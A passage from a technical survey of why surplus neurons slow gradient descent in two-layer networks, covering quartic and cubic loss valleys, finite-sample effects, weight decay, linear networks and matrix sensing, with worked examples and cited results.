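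With four samples, the floor rises as |v|⁴ in every direction if one input lies inside the triangle formed by the others. If the inputs form a convex quadrilateral, the floor stays at zero along two directions. For the corners of the square above, with v = (p, s), the loss on the floor is proportional to (p² − s²)². Gradient flow on this function keeps ps constant and converges linearly to a point where |p| = |s|, which is a zero-loss solution with v ≠ 0.

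| Typical samples in the running example | Start near a plane (idle neuron) | Start near the line (split neuron) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Linear, usually to an inexact student | Linear, usually to an inexact student |
| 4, one inside the triangle of the others | Linear, to the target | t⁻², to the target |
| 4, in a convex quadrilateral | Linear, to the target | Linear, usually to an inexact student |
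| 5 or more | Linear, to the target | t⁻², to the target |

The loss is Morse-Bott near typical points of a branch as long as the sample size n is at most r + (r−l)d, the largest Hessian rank on that branch. For a fast branch, this rank equals the codimension, so the rate is linear at every sample size. In the example with 50 student neurons, the fully split branches have linear rates up to 33 samples and slow rates from 503 samples on. Between those sizes, whether the rate is linear depends on the inputs.

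### Simulations with S-shaped neurons

Two years before Luo and colleagues, physicists had found the t⁻² law in a closely related model. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, studied students whose output weights are fixed and whose activation is the error function, erf(z/√2). In the notation used here, student and target compute

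(√m₀/m)·Σₖ σ(wₖ·x) and (1/√m₀)·Σⱼ σ(w̄ⱼ·x).

Training takes one gradient step per example and uses each Gaussian input once. The theory describes the limit of infinite input dimension d, with time measured as the number of examples divided by d. To first order in the step size, the training dynamics in this limit are gradient flow on the population loss.

The normalization determines what surplus neurons can do. If m is a multiple of m₀, the students can split evenly among the target neurons, with each group of m/m₀ students exactly reproducing one target neuron's output. Earlier work on such networks did not rescale the student's output this way, and the weights of the surplus neurons decayed to zero. With a single surplus neuron, the Hessian at that solution has full rank, because a small weight vector w changes the output by a multiple of w·x. The tail is therefore exponential there, whereas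 the even split under the rescaled normalization gives a power law.

Richert and colleagues computed the test error for a target with two neurons. The error fell exponentially with two student neurons, while with more it fell exponentially at first and then as t⁻². They also solved the case of four student neurons by expanding around the split solution, assuming that all student weights lie in the plane of the two target weights and that both pairs behave alike, which leaves four variables. The linearized equations have two negative eigenvalues, about −0.011 and −0.11 times the step size, and two zero eigenvalues.

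In the two zero modes, the neurons of a pair move in opposite directions, like v in the calculation above. Richert and colleagues found that these modes shrink as t^(−1/2), the other modes as t⁻¹ and the error as t⁻², and their numerical solution agrees. This supports the quartic calculation for infinitely many samples and an activation that is smooth but not generic, but it does not test the sample thresholds or the flows that end with idle neurons.

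Surplus neurons also lengthened an earlier phase of training, the plateau in the error before neurons specialize on different target neurons. The plateau's length grew in proportion to m because smaller output weights make each gradient step smaller. Increasing the step size in proportion to m removed the difference.

When the target's output is noisy, the error levels off at a positive floor, and a power law describes only the approach to that floor. For a noise variance of 0.01, Richert and colleagues found that the floor fell roughly as 1/m for students with m = 2, 4 and 6 neurons. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) had reported the opposite for students with fixed output weights, whose final error grew with the width because surplus neurons carried no information about the target and only picked up noise. The normalization is again the likely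 explanation, since neurons that share a target neuron average out their noise, whereas neurons that match no target neuron add theirs to the output.

Exact solutions have a different structure when the activation is quadratic. For this case, *On the Impact of Overparameterization on the Training* (2023) plots the simulated loss multiplied by t², using a student with d/2 neurons and a target with d/4 neurons.

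More recent work has studied related questions but not this rate. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025) considers ReLU students in thermal equilibrium, which amounts to training with random noise for an unlimited time. The students' test error falls as the inverse of the number of samples, whatever their width. This result concerns how much data is needed, so training time could still depend heavily on width.

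Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, followed gradient flow in networks with softplus and other smooth activations that could not fit their data exactly. They often found two neurons whose input weights converged to each other while their output weights grew without limit in opposite directions. The pair's combined output approaches cσ(w·x) + (u·x)σ′(w·x), for some vector u, which no pair of neurons with finite weights computes. If ε is half the distance between the input weights, the output weights grow as 1/ε and the slope of the loss along this path falls as ε³, so 1/ε grows only as t^(1/4) and the excess loss falls as t^(−1/2). Increasing 1/ε tenfold then takes 10,000 times as long, which is consistent with 1/ε never exceeding a few hundred in their runs. The loss ends above zero in these runs, so they do not test the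 t⁻² law, but they show that near-duplicate neurons can slow training even more when no exact solution is available.

### Escaping the valley with long steps

Gradient descent with a small constant step follows the same t⁻² law as gradient flow. In the numerical example, a step above 0.1 makes the fast coordinates diverge. But along the floor, the slope shrinks as |v|³ and the most useful step grows as 1/|v|². A standard rule due to Polyak sets the step size to L/|∇L|², which on the floor of the example is about 10/|v|², or 100,000 when |v| = 0.01.

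Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024) combine the two kinds of step in *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*. Many short steps bring the parameters close to the floor, which the paper terms the ravine. One long Polyak step then moves them much closer to the minimum but also off the floor, so the short steps begin again. For the one-variable loss x⁴/4, where there is no floor to leave, each Polyak step multiplies x by 3/4. For a loss that grows at least as the fourth power of the distance to a single minimum, Davis and colleagues proved that the combined method gets within ε of the minimum after order log²(1/ε) gradient evaluations. Convergence at a power-law rate would take order ε⁻² evaluations.

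One test of the method used the function x⁴ + 10(y − x²)², whose ravine is a parabola. Each round had 100 steps of constant size 0.0125 and one Polyak step. The combined method converged linearly over 50 rounds, while constant steps alone and Polyak steps alone converged sublinearly.

The theorem also covers minima that are not isolated, provided the Hessian has constant rank along them. In the running example, a typical point on the line meets both conditions once there are five typical samples, so the method should remove the slow phase there. The rank changes where the line meets the planes, so the theorem does not apply at those points. *A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive gradient descent* (2026) gives a simpler argument for convex functions, but the loss of a two-layer network is not convex near a split neuron, because it curves downward along v whenever the remaining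 errors on the samples have the wrong sign.

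## ReLU networks: how surplus neurons slow convergence

With smooth activations, the valley is quartic because two neurons that share a target neuron produce a small error on almost every input once their input weights differ. A ReLU neuron is linear except at its kink, so two ReLU neurons that share a target neuron produce an error only on inputs where one is active and the other is not. This makes the valley cubic. Gradient flow descends it faster than the quartic one, but the loss still decreases only as a power of time.

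### The cubic valley

A student network with two ReLU neurons and output weights fixed at one computes max(0, w₁·x) + max(0, w₂·x). Its target is max(0, w̄·x), where w̄ has length 1. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the loss L is half the mean squared error. Because the output weights are fixed, a neuron contributes nothing only when its input weights are zero. The exact solutions form a line segment, w₁ = cw̄ and w₂ = (1−c)w̄ with c between 0 and 1.

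Start at c = 1/2 and pull the neurons apart, to w₁ = w̄/2 + u and w₂ = w̄/2 − u, where u is perpendicular to w̄ and has length s. Each neuron now makes an angle φ with w̄, with tan φ = 2s. Where both neurons are active, their outputs add up to w̄·x, which is correct. Where neither is active, the output is zero, also correct. Where only one is active, the output is too large by

|u·x| − |w̄·x|/2.

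These inputs fill a wedge between the two planes on which the neurons switch on. The wedge has probability 2φ/π, and the error inside it is of order φ. A squared error of order φ² on a set of probability of order φ gives a loss of order φ³, and the integral gives

L ≈ φ³/(6π) ≈ 4s³/(3π).

Changing s moves both neurons, so the flow along the valley is ds/dt = −½ dL/ds = −2s²/π. Its solution approaches s = π/(2t), so

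φ ≈ π/t and L ≈ π²/(6t³).

At t = 100 the neurons are still 1.8 degrees from the target, and the loss is about 1.6×10⁻⁶. A student with a single neuron has curvature 1/2 in every direction at its minimum, and its loss falls as e^(−t).

| Student near a one-neuron target | Error at angle φ | Loss | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU neuron | Order φ on half of the inputs | φ² | Exponential |
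| Two ReLU neurons | Order φ on a share 2φ/π of the inputs | φ³ | t⁻³ |
| Two smooth neurons | Order φ² on almost all inputs | φ⁴ | t⁻² |

Along the valley, the gradient norm is about 1.6·L^(2/3), so the Łojasiewicz exponent is 2/3, as expected for a cubic valley. The ratio |∇L|²/L equals 6s/π, which shrinks to zero with s, so the PL inequality does not hold near the solution for any positive constant.

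For an uneven split, the same calculation gives L ≈ 8π²c²(1−c)²/(3t³). The even split is therefore the slowest, and at c = 0.1 the loss is about one eighth as large at the same late time. But in smooth networks with trainable output weights, the even split was the fastest. The results differ because the output weights here are fixed, so a neuron with a small share has a short input weight vector. Moving a short vector by a given distance turns it through a larger angle.

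### No PL inequality near the minima

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that the PL inequality fails in this way for larger networks too. They kept the output weights at one and the inputs Gaussian, and allowed any number of target neurons, as long as their input weights are orthogonal and have length one. At every global minimum, each student neuron is then a nonnegative multiple of one target neuron, and the coefficients for each target neuron add up to one.

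Without surplus neurons there are m₀! isolated minima. At each one, the mean squared error has curvature at least 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09 in every direction, so gradient flow that starts close enough converges exponentially. With even one surplus neuron, every minimum at which all student neurons are nonzero has points arbitrarily close to it where the loss curves downward in some direction, so the loss is not even locally convex. PL also fails, even if each neuron may move only perpendicular to its own weight vector, a restriction that rules out motion along the set of minima. The proof moves apart two neurons that share a target neuron, as in the calculation above.

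Safran and colleagues also found that the bad directions are rare in one sense. Suppose q student neurons share each target neuron equally. To leading order, the curvature along a displacement depends only on the sum of the displacements within each group of q neurons, and a random displacement almost never makes all these sums zero. Safran and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why training works, and proved that gradient descent with small random perturbations converges under a condition of this kind.

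But the direction of approach under gradient flow is not random, because the flow removes the group sums exponentially fast and leaves exactly the part of the displacement that has no curvature. With ten neurons per target neuron, that part covers 90% of the dimensions in which neurons can move perpendicular to their weights. The approach therefore begins along favourable directions and ends along the rare ones.

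### A weaker bound for any number of target neurons

Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, replaced PL with a weaker inequality that surplus neurons do not destroy. If the loss is below a threshold, then

|∇L| ≥ κL.

The threshold and κ depend on the target, for example on the smallest angle between two of its neurons, but not on the student's width. The bound ‖∇L‖ ≥ κL is the Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent 1. It implies that L ≤ 1/(κ²t) after gradient flow has run for time t, and that gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε.

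Their neurons use the absolute value |z| as the activation instead of ReLU. Each neuron's output weight equals the length of its input weight vector, which keeps all output weights nonnegative and makes the loss smoother. With the absolute value, every student neuron at zero loss lies along a target neuron. This rules out the cancellation described earlier, in which a ReLU student with input weights −u, −v and u + v reproduces a target with input weights u, v and −(u + v) although none of its neurons matches a target neuron.

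The proof uses a direction that moves each student neuron near a target neuron towards a share of that target neuron, and every other student neuron towards zero. To show that the loss decreases in this direction, Zhou and colleagues first prove that at loss ε every target neuron has a student neuron within an angle of order ε^(1/3). The function |w̄·x| has a fold on the plane w̄·x = 0, and only another neuron that folds along nearly the same plane can cancel it. If the nearest student neuron is at an angle δ, a strip around the fold contributes a loss of at least order δ³, which is again the cubic law.

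They then split the student's error into two parts. The first depends only on the weighted sum of the student neurons around each target neuron, and it behaves like the error of a student without surplus neurons, with positive curvature in every direction. The second arises because student neurons around the same target neuron switch on or off at slightly different planes. This part stays bounded when the loss is small, so each weighted sum must lie close to its target neuron.

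This theorem is local, so the student must start below the threshold. One way to get there is to draw the neurons' directions at random and fit their sizes by least squares, but the proof then needs a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the input dimension. If the algorithm first estimates the space spanned by the target neurons and draws the directions from it, the number grows exponentially with m₀ instead.

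### The exact rate for one target neuron

Xu and Du's t⁻³ theorem for a one-neuron target covers all of training from small random weights, not only the final approach to a global minimum. The proof divides training into three phases.

**Alignment.** While the weights are small, the student's own output is negligible and each neuron responds only to the target. A neuron at angle φ from w̄ moves with velocity

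(1/2π)·[sin φ · (w/|w|) + (π − φ)w̄].

The second term always points along w̄, so every neuron turns towards the target. By the end of this phase all angles are small, and the neurons' projections onto w̄ differ by at most a factor of two.

In the growth phase, the neurons lengthen along w̄. The missing length H = 1 − Σₖ wₖ·w̄ falls roughly as e^(−mt/2), and the loss also falls exponentially. The difficult step is to show that the angles φₖ stay small. Each neuron's gradient depends on all the others in this phase, so a bound on any single angle would involve the other angles. Xu and Du therefore bound the sum of sin²(φₖ/2) over all neurons.

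**Local convergence.** Once H is small, the remaining error comes mostly from the wedges between neurons. Here the proof needs a gradient bound sharper than |∇L| ≥ κL, and it obtains

|∇L| ≥ C·L^(2/3)

for a constant C that depends on m. Both bounds compare the gradient with the step from the current point to a global minimum. The earlier proof allowed that minimum to be far away. Xu and Du choose one that gives each neuron a share of w̄ proportional to its current projection, and it lies within a distance of order L^(1/3). The gradient along the step is at least L divided by the length of the step, so the exponent improves from 1 to 2/3.

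Improving the exponent in the Łojasiewicz inequality from 1 to 2/3 also keeps the neurons away from zero, where the loss is not smooth and its curvature grows in proportion to 1/|wₖ|. The inequality with exponent 1 does not bound the length of the remaining path. With exponent 2/3 it does, and the path is short enough that every neuron's norm stays between 1/(4m) and 4/m.

For the lower bound on the loss, let zₖ be the part of wₖ perpendicular to w̄, and let

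Z = Σⱼ<ₖ |zⱼ − zₖ|.

Gradient flow reduces Z at a rate of at most order Z², so Z is at least of order 1/t. The loss is at least a constant times Z³, so it is at least of order t⁻³. A student with one neuron has no pairs, so this obstacle does not arise.

As with smooth neurons, identical starting weights avoid the slow phase because Z stays at zero. The neurons then act as one neuron that moves m times as fast, so in that case surplus neurons speed up training. Starting weights that are all parallel to w̄ also avoid the slow phase. But weights that start close to these exceptions behave differently. When the angle between any two of the perpendicular parts zₖ is less than 90°, the flow increases the largest of these angles.

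When the m neurons form two equal clumps, each clump behaves like one neuron that moves m/2 times as fast under gradient flow, so the loss at a given late time is smaller by a factor of (m/2)³. Gradient descent still needs about the same number of steps to reach a given loss, because the largest Hessian eigenvalue is m/2, which limits the stable step size to 4/m. The first surplus neuron changes the decay from exponential to a power law, but in this example additional ones do not slow convergence further.

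### When the slow phase begins

The theorem gives the rate in the limit of long times, and the initial scale decides when that limit applies. While the neurons grow along w̄, their perpendicular parts change only by a constant factor, so at the end of the growth phase s is still of the order of the initial weights. Call this value s₀. Solving ds/dt = −2s²/π from there gives

s(t) = 1/(1/s₀ + 2t/π).

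s hardly changes until t is about π/(2s₀). For two neurons and s₀ = 0.001, the loss falls exponentially to about 4×10⁻¹⁰ by t ≈ 10, then takes another 1,570 units of time to fall by a further factor of eight. With smaller initial weights, the slow phase therefore starts later and at a lower loss.

The theorem requires initial weights of order m^(−4226)/√d or less. For m = 2, m^(−4226) is about 10⁻¹²⁷², and the slow phase would start at a loss near 10⁻³⁸¹⁶, far below the smallest number that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can represent. The exponent surely comes from the proof technique and not the network.

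Xu and Du ran their simulations with far larger initial weights than the theorem covers, drawn with standard deviation 0.1, a step size η of 0.05 and a target of length one. Students with two or more neurons converged much more slowly than a single neuron. To estimate the power of t at which the loss decays, they plotted the logarithm of the loss to base ηT, where T is the number of steps, and it drifted towards −3. The drift is slow because a constant factor C in the loss shifts this estimate by ln C / ln(ηT), which shrinks only logarithmically. The simulations support the t⁻³ law outside the theorem's range.

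### Finitely many samples

A finite training set changes the end of the process, because a narrow enough wedge contains no samples. Suppose the two neurons still add up to w̄. With n samples, the training loss (half the mean squared error) is

(1/2n) Σᵢ max(0, |u·xᵢ| − |w̄·xᵢ|/2)².

It is zero whenever |u·xᵢ| ≤ |w̄·xᵢ|/2 for every sample, which means that no sample lies inside the wedge. If w̄·xᵢ is nonzero for every sample, this holds for every sufficiently short u, so the valley has a flat floor of positive width.

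Because of the floor, every neighbourhood of a solution that splits the target neuron into two nonzero parts contains students that fit all the samples but differ from the target inside the wedge. This holds for any number of samples. The sample thresholds for recovery from Luo and colleagues do not apply here because they assume an analytic activation.

The approach to the floor is exponential. Take two-dimensional inputs and suppose that one sample remains in the wedge, with error e and a component q along u. Samples outside the wedge hold the sum of the neurons at w̄, at a rate of order one, and the last sample slowly closes the gap:

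de/dt = −(q²/2n)·e.

The training loss falls as e^(−q²t/n). The edge of the wedge moves up to the last sample and stops there, so the sample never quite leaves the wedge, and the neurons' angle stops shrinking.

The wedge contains 2nφ/π samples on average, which is about 2n/t when φ ≈ π/t. This average falls to one at about t = 2n, when the training loss changes from power-law to exponential decay and is about 0.2/n³. For n = 1,000, this happens at t ≈ 2,000, with a loss of about 2×10⁻¹⁰. The training loss then goes to zero, while the loss on new inputs stays at about this level.

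In higher dimensions the power law should end sooner. When the wedge holds fewer samples than u has free components, small corrections to u can fit them all without reducing the angle to zero. The crossover then comes when roughly d samples are left in the wedge, at t ≈ 2n/d and a loss of about 0.2(d/n)³. This is an estimate, not a theorem.

This and the role of the initial weights limit the period in which a power law is visible. For two-dimensional inputs, the period runs from about t = π/(2s₀) to t = 2n, and there is no such period when s₀ is below about 0.8/n. With 1,000 samples and initial weights much smaller than 0.001, the wedge is already empty after the alignment phase, so the training loss should fall exponentially throughout.

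*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) provides some independent support. It proves that gradient flow converges exponentially on n nearly uncorrelated inputs in dimension of order n², with only order log n neurons. For orthogonal inputs, the rate is at least of order 1/n and at most of order 1/√n, and in experiments the average rate was of order 1/√n. The final rate is therefore positive for every n but shrinks as n grows. The labels do not come from a target network, so the paper does not test the crossover itself.

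Training on new samples at every step removes the floor. Zhou and colleagues extended their local theorem to this case, but the batch size needed to reach a loss of ε grows as d²/ε³.

### Trainable output weights and weight decay

If the output weights can change, a surplus neuron can also become idle with nonzero input weights. One such solution for the one-neuron target has a₁w₁ = w̄, a₂ = 0 and w₂ not parallel to w̄. Nearby solutions form a smooth surface of dimension d + 1, since w₂ is free and a₁ and w₁ can be rescaled with their product fixed. The loss curves upward in the other d + 1 directions, so PL holds and the flow converges exponentially. The loss still has the cubic valley around split solutions, so the rate depends on which solution the flow reaches, as in smooth networks.

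The relative size of input and output weights can influence that choice. Under gradient flow, aₖ² − |wₖ|² stays constant for every ReLU neuron, so any initial imbalance persists. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, for a Gaussian ReLU model, that a suitable imbalance makes one designated student neuron learn the target while the coefficient of every redundant neuron vanishes. If the redundant neurons keep input weights that are not parallel to w̄, the count above implies that the flow converges exponentially.

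Output weights of both signs also allow pairs of neurons to cancel each other, and nothing in the loss shrinks these pairs. When the cancellation is only approximate, it is hard to predict how these neurons move. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (Zhou and Ge, 2024) handles this with weight decay, which adds (λ/2) times the sum of all squared weights to the loss.

Weight decay pushes the input and output weights of each neuron towards equal size. When they are equal, the penalty is λ Σₖ |aₖ||wₖ|, which favours solutions with few active neurons and penalises neurons that cancel each other. The penalty also moves the minimum. For a single neuron with aw = cw̄, the loss plus penalty is ¼(c−1)² + λc, which is smallest at c = 1 − 2λ, where the loss alone is λ². The target is recovered only as λ goes to zero, so Zhou and Ge halve λ repeatedly and let gradient descent converge between halvings.

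Their target may have many neurons and output weights of either sign, but its input weights must span a low-dimensional space, and no two may be parallel or nearly parallel. They first subtract the mean and the linear part from the labels, and the student has a trainable linear term. Training starts with one gradient step on all weights, then a convex fit of the neurons' sizes with their directions fixed, and then ordinary gradient descent on both layers. The required width depends only on the target, but it is exponential in the dimension of the space its neurons span. In the limit, every student neuron either lies along a target neuron, up to sign, or vanishes.

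The key step is another gradient bound. Let ζ be the gap between the current penalized loss and the best value that a network of any width can achieve. For ζ between orders λ² and λ^(9/5),

|∇L_λ|² ≥ C·ζ⁴/λ².

Integrating this along gradient flow shows that ζ falls to order λ² within a time of order λ⁻⁴. Reaching a loss of ε requires λ of order √ε, which gives an upper bound on the time of order 1/ε². The true time in the two-neuron example is much shorter. Tilting the two halves of a neuron by an angle φ in opposite directions, with their sum fixed, raises their total length from 1 to 1/cos φ, which adds about λφ²/2 to the penalty. For φ below 3πλ, this quadratic term is larger than the cubic term φ³/(6π), and the angle shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to λ. If λ is halved repeatedly, the total time should be of order 1/√ε.

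Without weight decay, the loss falls as t⁻³ and reaches ε in a time of order ε^(−1/3), which is even shorter. Weight decay therefore does not fix the slowdown in this example. It is useful because it removes the cancelling neurons that the proof could not otherwise handle. Zhou's doctoral thesis at Duke University, *Optimization Dynamics in Mildly Overparametrized Models* (2024), presents both local results. Plain gradient descent recovers the target when the output weights are positive, and gradient descent with weight decay does so when they can have either sign.

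### Several target neurons

In *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025) extended the t⁻³ upper bound to targets with several orthogonal neurons of equal length, again with output weights of one and Gaussian inputs. Their proof follows the three phases of Xu and Du, and assumes that each student neuron starts at an angle clearly below 90 degrees to exactly one target neuron and nearly perpendicular to the rest, and that the target neurons attract similar numbers of student neurons. Random directions in high dimension are nearly perpendicular to every target neuron, so they do not satisfy the first condition.

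In the proof under this assumption, each neuron turns towards its nearest target neuron while the weights are small, but the gradient formula does not seem to allow that. A small neuron that points along w̄₁ still has a velocity component of w̄₂/4 towards a second, orthogonal target neuron, so it turns away from w̄₁. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, prove a theorem that supports this objection. For target neurons of equal length with equal angles of at most 90 degrees between them, the part of the loss that dominates at small weights has a unique minimum over neuron directions, where every student neuron points along the average of the target neurons.

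The objection concerns only the early phase. Once a balanced group of student neurons surrounds each target neuron and the loss is small, the local argument for t⁻³ does not depend on how the students got there. In the simulations of Zhu and colleagues, students with 12 to 40 neurons did align with targets of two or four neurons. These runs took 5,000 steps of size 0.0005, or 2.5 units of flow time, which is short for measuring a power law. Each step used a new batch of 512 samples.

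Li and colleagues studied the early phase in the smallest case, with two student neurons, two target neurons at an angle of at most 90 degrees, and no surplus. Starting from small weights, both student neurons first turn towards the bisector of the target neurons and approach a saddle where they point the same way. They then separate, and from typical starting points each ends at its own target neuron. When the target neurons are orthogonal, the result of Safran and colleagues shows that the final approach is exponential. According to Li and colleagues, earlier analyses with several target neurons either start close enough to the solution to skip this alignment and separation, or require an exponentially large width.

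The cubic valley also appears for a linear target, which is not a sum of positive ReLU neurons. A linear function is the difference of two ReLU neurons with opposite input weights, so a third student neuron is surplus. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs a cubic family of students around this two-neuron solution and shows that no fixed PL constant holds near it when the student has three or more neurons.

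## Linear and quadratic networks: how initialization sets the rate

With output weights fixed at one, surplus ReLU neurons slow gradient flow from almost every small random start. Linear and quadratic networks also have valleys where gradient flow is slow, but their equations are simple enough to solve. The solutions show that, on the same loss, the starting weights can determine whether gradient flow converges at a power-law or an exponential rate.

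### Two weights and one conserved quantity

Take a linear neuron with input weight b and output weight a, so that it computes ab·x, and let its target be zero. A surplus neuron is in this position once the other neurons have learned the target. For inputs with mean square one, half the mean squared error is

L = ½(ab)².

Up to a constant factor, this is the earlier example u²v², whose minima are two crossing axes. Gradient flow follows

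da/dt = −ab²,  db/dt = −a²b.

Both a² and b² therefore shrink at the rate 2a²b², so their difference δ = a² − b², the imbalance, stays constant. A balanced start (δ = 0) leads straight to the crossing. Otherwise, the flow ends at distance √|δ| from the crossing, on the a-axis if δ > 0 and on the b-axis if δ < 0.

The product p = ab obeys dp/dt = −p(a² + b²), and a² + b² equals √(δ² + 4p²). For δ > 0 and p > 0 the solution is

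p(t) = δ / (2 sinh(δ(t + t₀))),

where t₀ depends on the start. While δ(t + t₀) is small, p is close to 1/(2(t + t₀)), and the loss falls as 1/(8t²). Later it falls as e^(−2δt). A balanced start never leaves the first stage.

For example, starting from a² = b² = 1 gives a loss of 0.0041 at t = 5 and 1.2×10⁻⁵ at t = 100. Starting from a² = 1.05 and b² = 0.95 gives 0.0037 and 9×10⁻¹² at the same times. Since |∇L|² = 2(a² + b²)L, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz constant at the end point is |δ|. Random weights of size α typically give an imbalance of order α², so the loss follows the power law for a time of order 1/α².

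A nonzero target y removes most of the difference. For the loss ½(y − ab)², Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, compute the relative speed exactly:

−(dL/dt)/L = 2√(δ² + 4(ab)²).

Near a solution ab = y, the loss decays at a rate of at least 4|y|, even from a balanced start. The flow converges exponentially if the start is unbalanced, or if the initial product ab is closer to y than zero is. A balanced start with the wrong sign can fail to reach a solution. For example, if y = 1 and a = −b, both weights shrink to zero and the loss approaches ½.

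Gradient descent conserves the imbalance only approximately. A step of size η on ½(ab)² multiplies the imbalance δ by 1 − η²a²b². The effect is small when η is small. For example, a whole run from ab = 1 with η = 0.01 removes at most about 0.5% of δ. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) points out that this systematic shrinkage moves the end point towards flatter minima. On this loss, final convergence is also slower at a flatter minimum.

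### Two-layer linear networks

A linear network with m neurons and several outputs computes VWᵀx. Column k of W holds the input weights of neuron k, and column k of V its output weights. Only the matrix M = VWᵀ matters for the output. Min and colleagues use the fact that gradient flow keeps the whole m×m matrix

WᵀW − VᵀV

constant. Its diagonal holds the imbalance of each neuron. Its off-diagonal entries compare pairs of neurons, and they can keep convergence exponential when every neuron is balanced by itself. Two neurons with one input and one output, with (input, output) weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), have zero imbalance each, but the off-diagonal entry is 2.

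From a balanced start, where the conserved matrix is zero, the rate depends on the rank of the target matrix M\*. The lower bound of Min and colleagues is proportional to the smallest singular value of the current M. If M\* has full rank, that value is positive near the solution and the flow converges linearly. If M\* has lower rank, the target is zero in some directions, and neurons not needed to fit M\* contribute small products like ab above in those directions. These products decay as 1/t when they are balanced. A network whose width equals the rank of M\* has no such extra neurons.

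In *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, Zhang and Peyré (October 2026) prove that gradient flow converges exponentially whatever the rank of the target. They write the network as M = VWᵀ/m and speed up the flow by a factor of m, which makes times comparable across widths. They assume that the loss, as a function of M, has a Lipschitz gradient and satisfies the PL inequality with a constant κ. Squared error meets both assumptions, with κ equal to the smallest positive eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix.

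Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to M. Along the flow, the loss falls at a speed of at least

(λ_min(WWᵀ/m) + λ_min(VVᵀ/m))·|G|²,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. It remains to keep at least one of the two eigenvalues away from zero. Stack each neuron's input and output weights into one vector, and let Σ be the average of these vectors' outer products. Let J be the diagonal matrix with +1 for every input weight and −1 for every output weight. The flow changes Σ to ΦΣΦᵀ, where the matrix Φ satisfies ΦJΦᵀ = J. So if Σ − aJ has no negative eigenvalues at the start, it never acquires any. Let a₊ be the largest a ≥ 0 for which this holds, and a₋ the largest for Σ + aJ. Then WWᵀ/m always has eigenvalues of at least a₊, and VVᵀ/m of at least a₋. With g = a₊ + a₋,

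loss(t) − minimum ≤ (loss(0) − minimum)·e^(−2κgt).

If all weights are initialized independently with variance σ², and the network is wide enough for Σ to be close to σ² times the identity, then g is close to 2σ² and the rate is about 4κσ². For the single neuron with one input, g = |a² − b²|, which gives exactly the decay e^(−2δt) found above. With several inputs and one output, a single neuron has g = a² − |w|² if that is positive, and g = 0 otherwise. The sign matters because errors perpendicular to w shrink at a rate set by a² alone.

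The theorem requires g > 0, so the network must have at least as many neurons as the smaller of its input and output dimensions. g is positive even when all output weights start at zero, as long as the input weights span the input space. Without the condition, training can stall. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and every neuron connects only the first input to the first output, while the target connects the second input to the second output. The gradient is then zero, so the weights never move.

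A random start keeps a fraction 1 − ε of the rate once the width exceeds a constant times r/ε², where r is the rank of the average Σ. Zhang and Peyré also prove that gradient descent with a small enough step τ multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − κτg/√2 per step. Every such start has a guaranteed positive rate, but that rate is proportional to σ². With small weights and a low-rank target, the final phase is exponential but still very long.

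### Matrix sensing: the cost of surplus rank

Matrix sensing is the problem of recovering an unknown low-rank matrix from n measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. Gradient descent is often run on a factored form of the matrix. If the target is a d×d positive semidefinite matrix (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues) of rank m₀, the model can take the symmetric form XXᵀ, where X has m columns. The asymmetric form FGᵀ, a two-layer linear network with m neurons, has two separate factors and also handles targets that are not symmetric.

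*How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (Xiong, Ding and Du, 2023) compares the two forms under small random initializations of scale α. When m = m₀, both converge exponentially. With extra columns (m > m₀), the squared error of the symmetric form falls no faster than T⁻² in the number of steps T. Earlier work had proved a matching upper bound, so the T⁻² rate is tight.

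The proof of the lower bound tracks Z, the sum of the squared entries in the rows of X that should vanish because the target is zero there. One step of size η multiplies Z by no less than 1 − O(ηZ), so Z cannot shrink faster than 1/T, and the squared error is at least Z²/d. In the symmetric form both factors are the same weights, so there is no imbalance between them to speed up convergence. In the smallest case the loss is ½x⁴, a quartic valley. The theorem assumes that every entry of the matrix is observed, and its proof needs m to be at least of order (m₀ times the target's condition number)⁸, up to logarithms, although the quartic valley already appears with a single surplus column.

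For the asymmetric form, Xiong and colleagues deliberately unbalance the factors by starting F at scale α and G at scale α/3. With surplus columns, the error then falls as e^(−cα²T), where c depends on the step size. An example with one surplus column shows that the rate does depend on α. Its surplus part consists of two numbers, a and b, that start at α and α/3 and follow gradient flow on ½(ab)². Their imbalance a² − b² stays at 8α²/9, so the squared error falls as e^(−16α²t/9).

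At α = 0.01, the surplus part starts with a squared error of only 1.1×10⁻⁹, but reducing that error a hundredfold takes a time of about 26,000. At α = 0.1, the error starts at 1.1×10⁻⁵ and a hundredfold reduction takes 260. The slow phase doesn't matter if an error of order α⁴ is acceptable.

Xiong and colleagues also remove the rate's dependence on the initial scale α by changing a single step. Once the error is small, they multiply F by a matrix that makes all its singular values equal to a small constant β, and multiply G by the inverse. This raises the imbalance from order α² to a size set by the target. The product FGᵀ and the loss stay the same, but the parameters move to a place where the valley is steeper.

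Many analyses do the opposite and add a penalty for imbalance, which keeps the factors at similar sizes. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing*, study the penalty ⅛|FᵀF − GᵀG|². For two numbers, the penalized loss is

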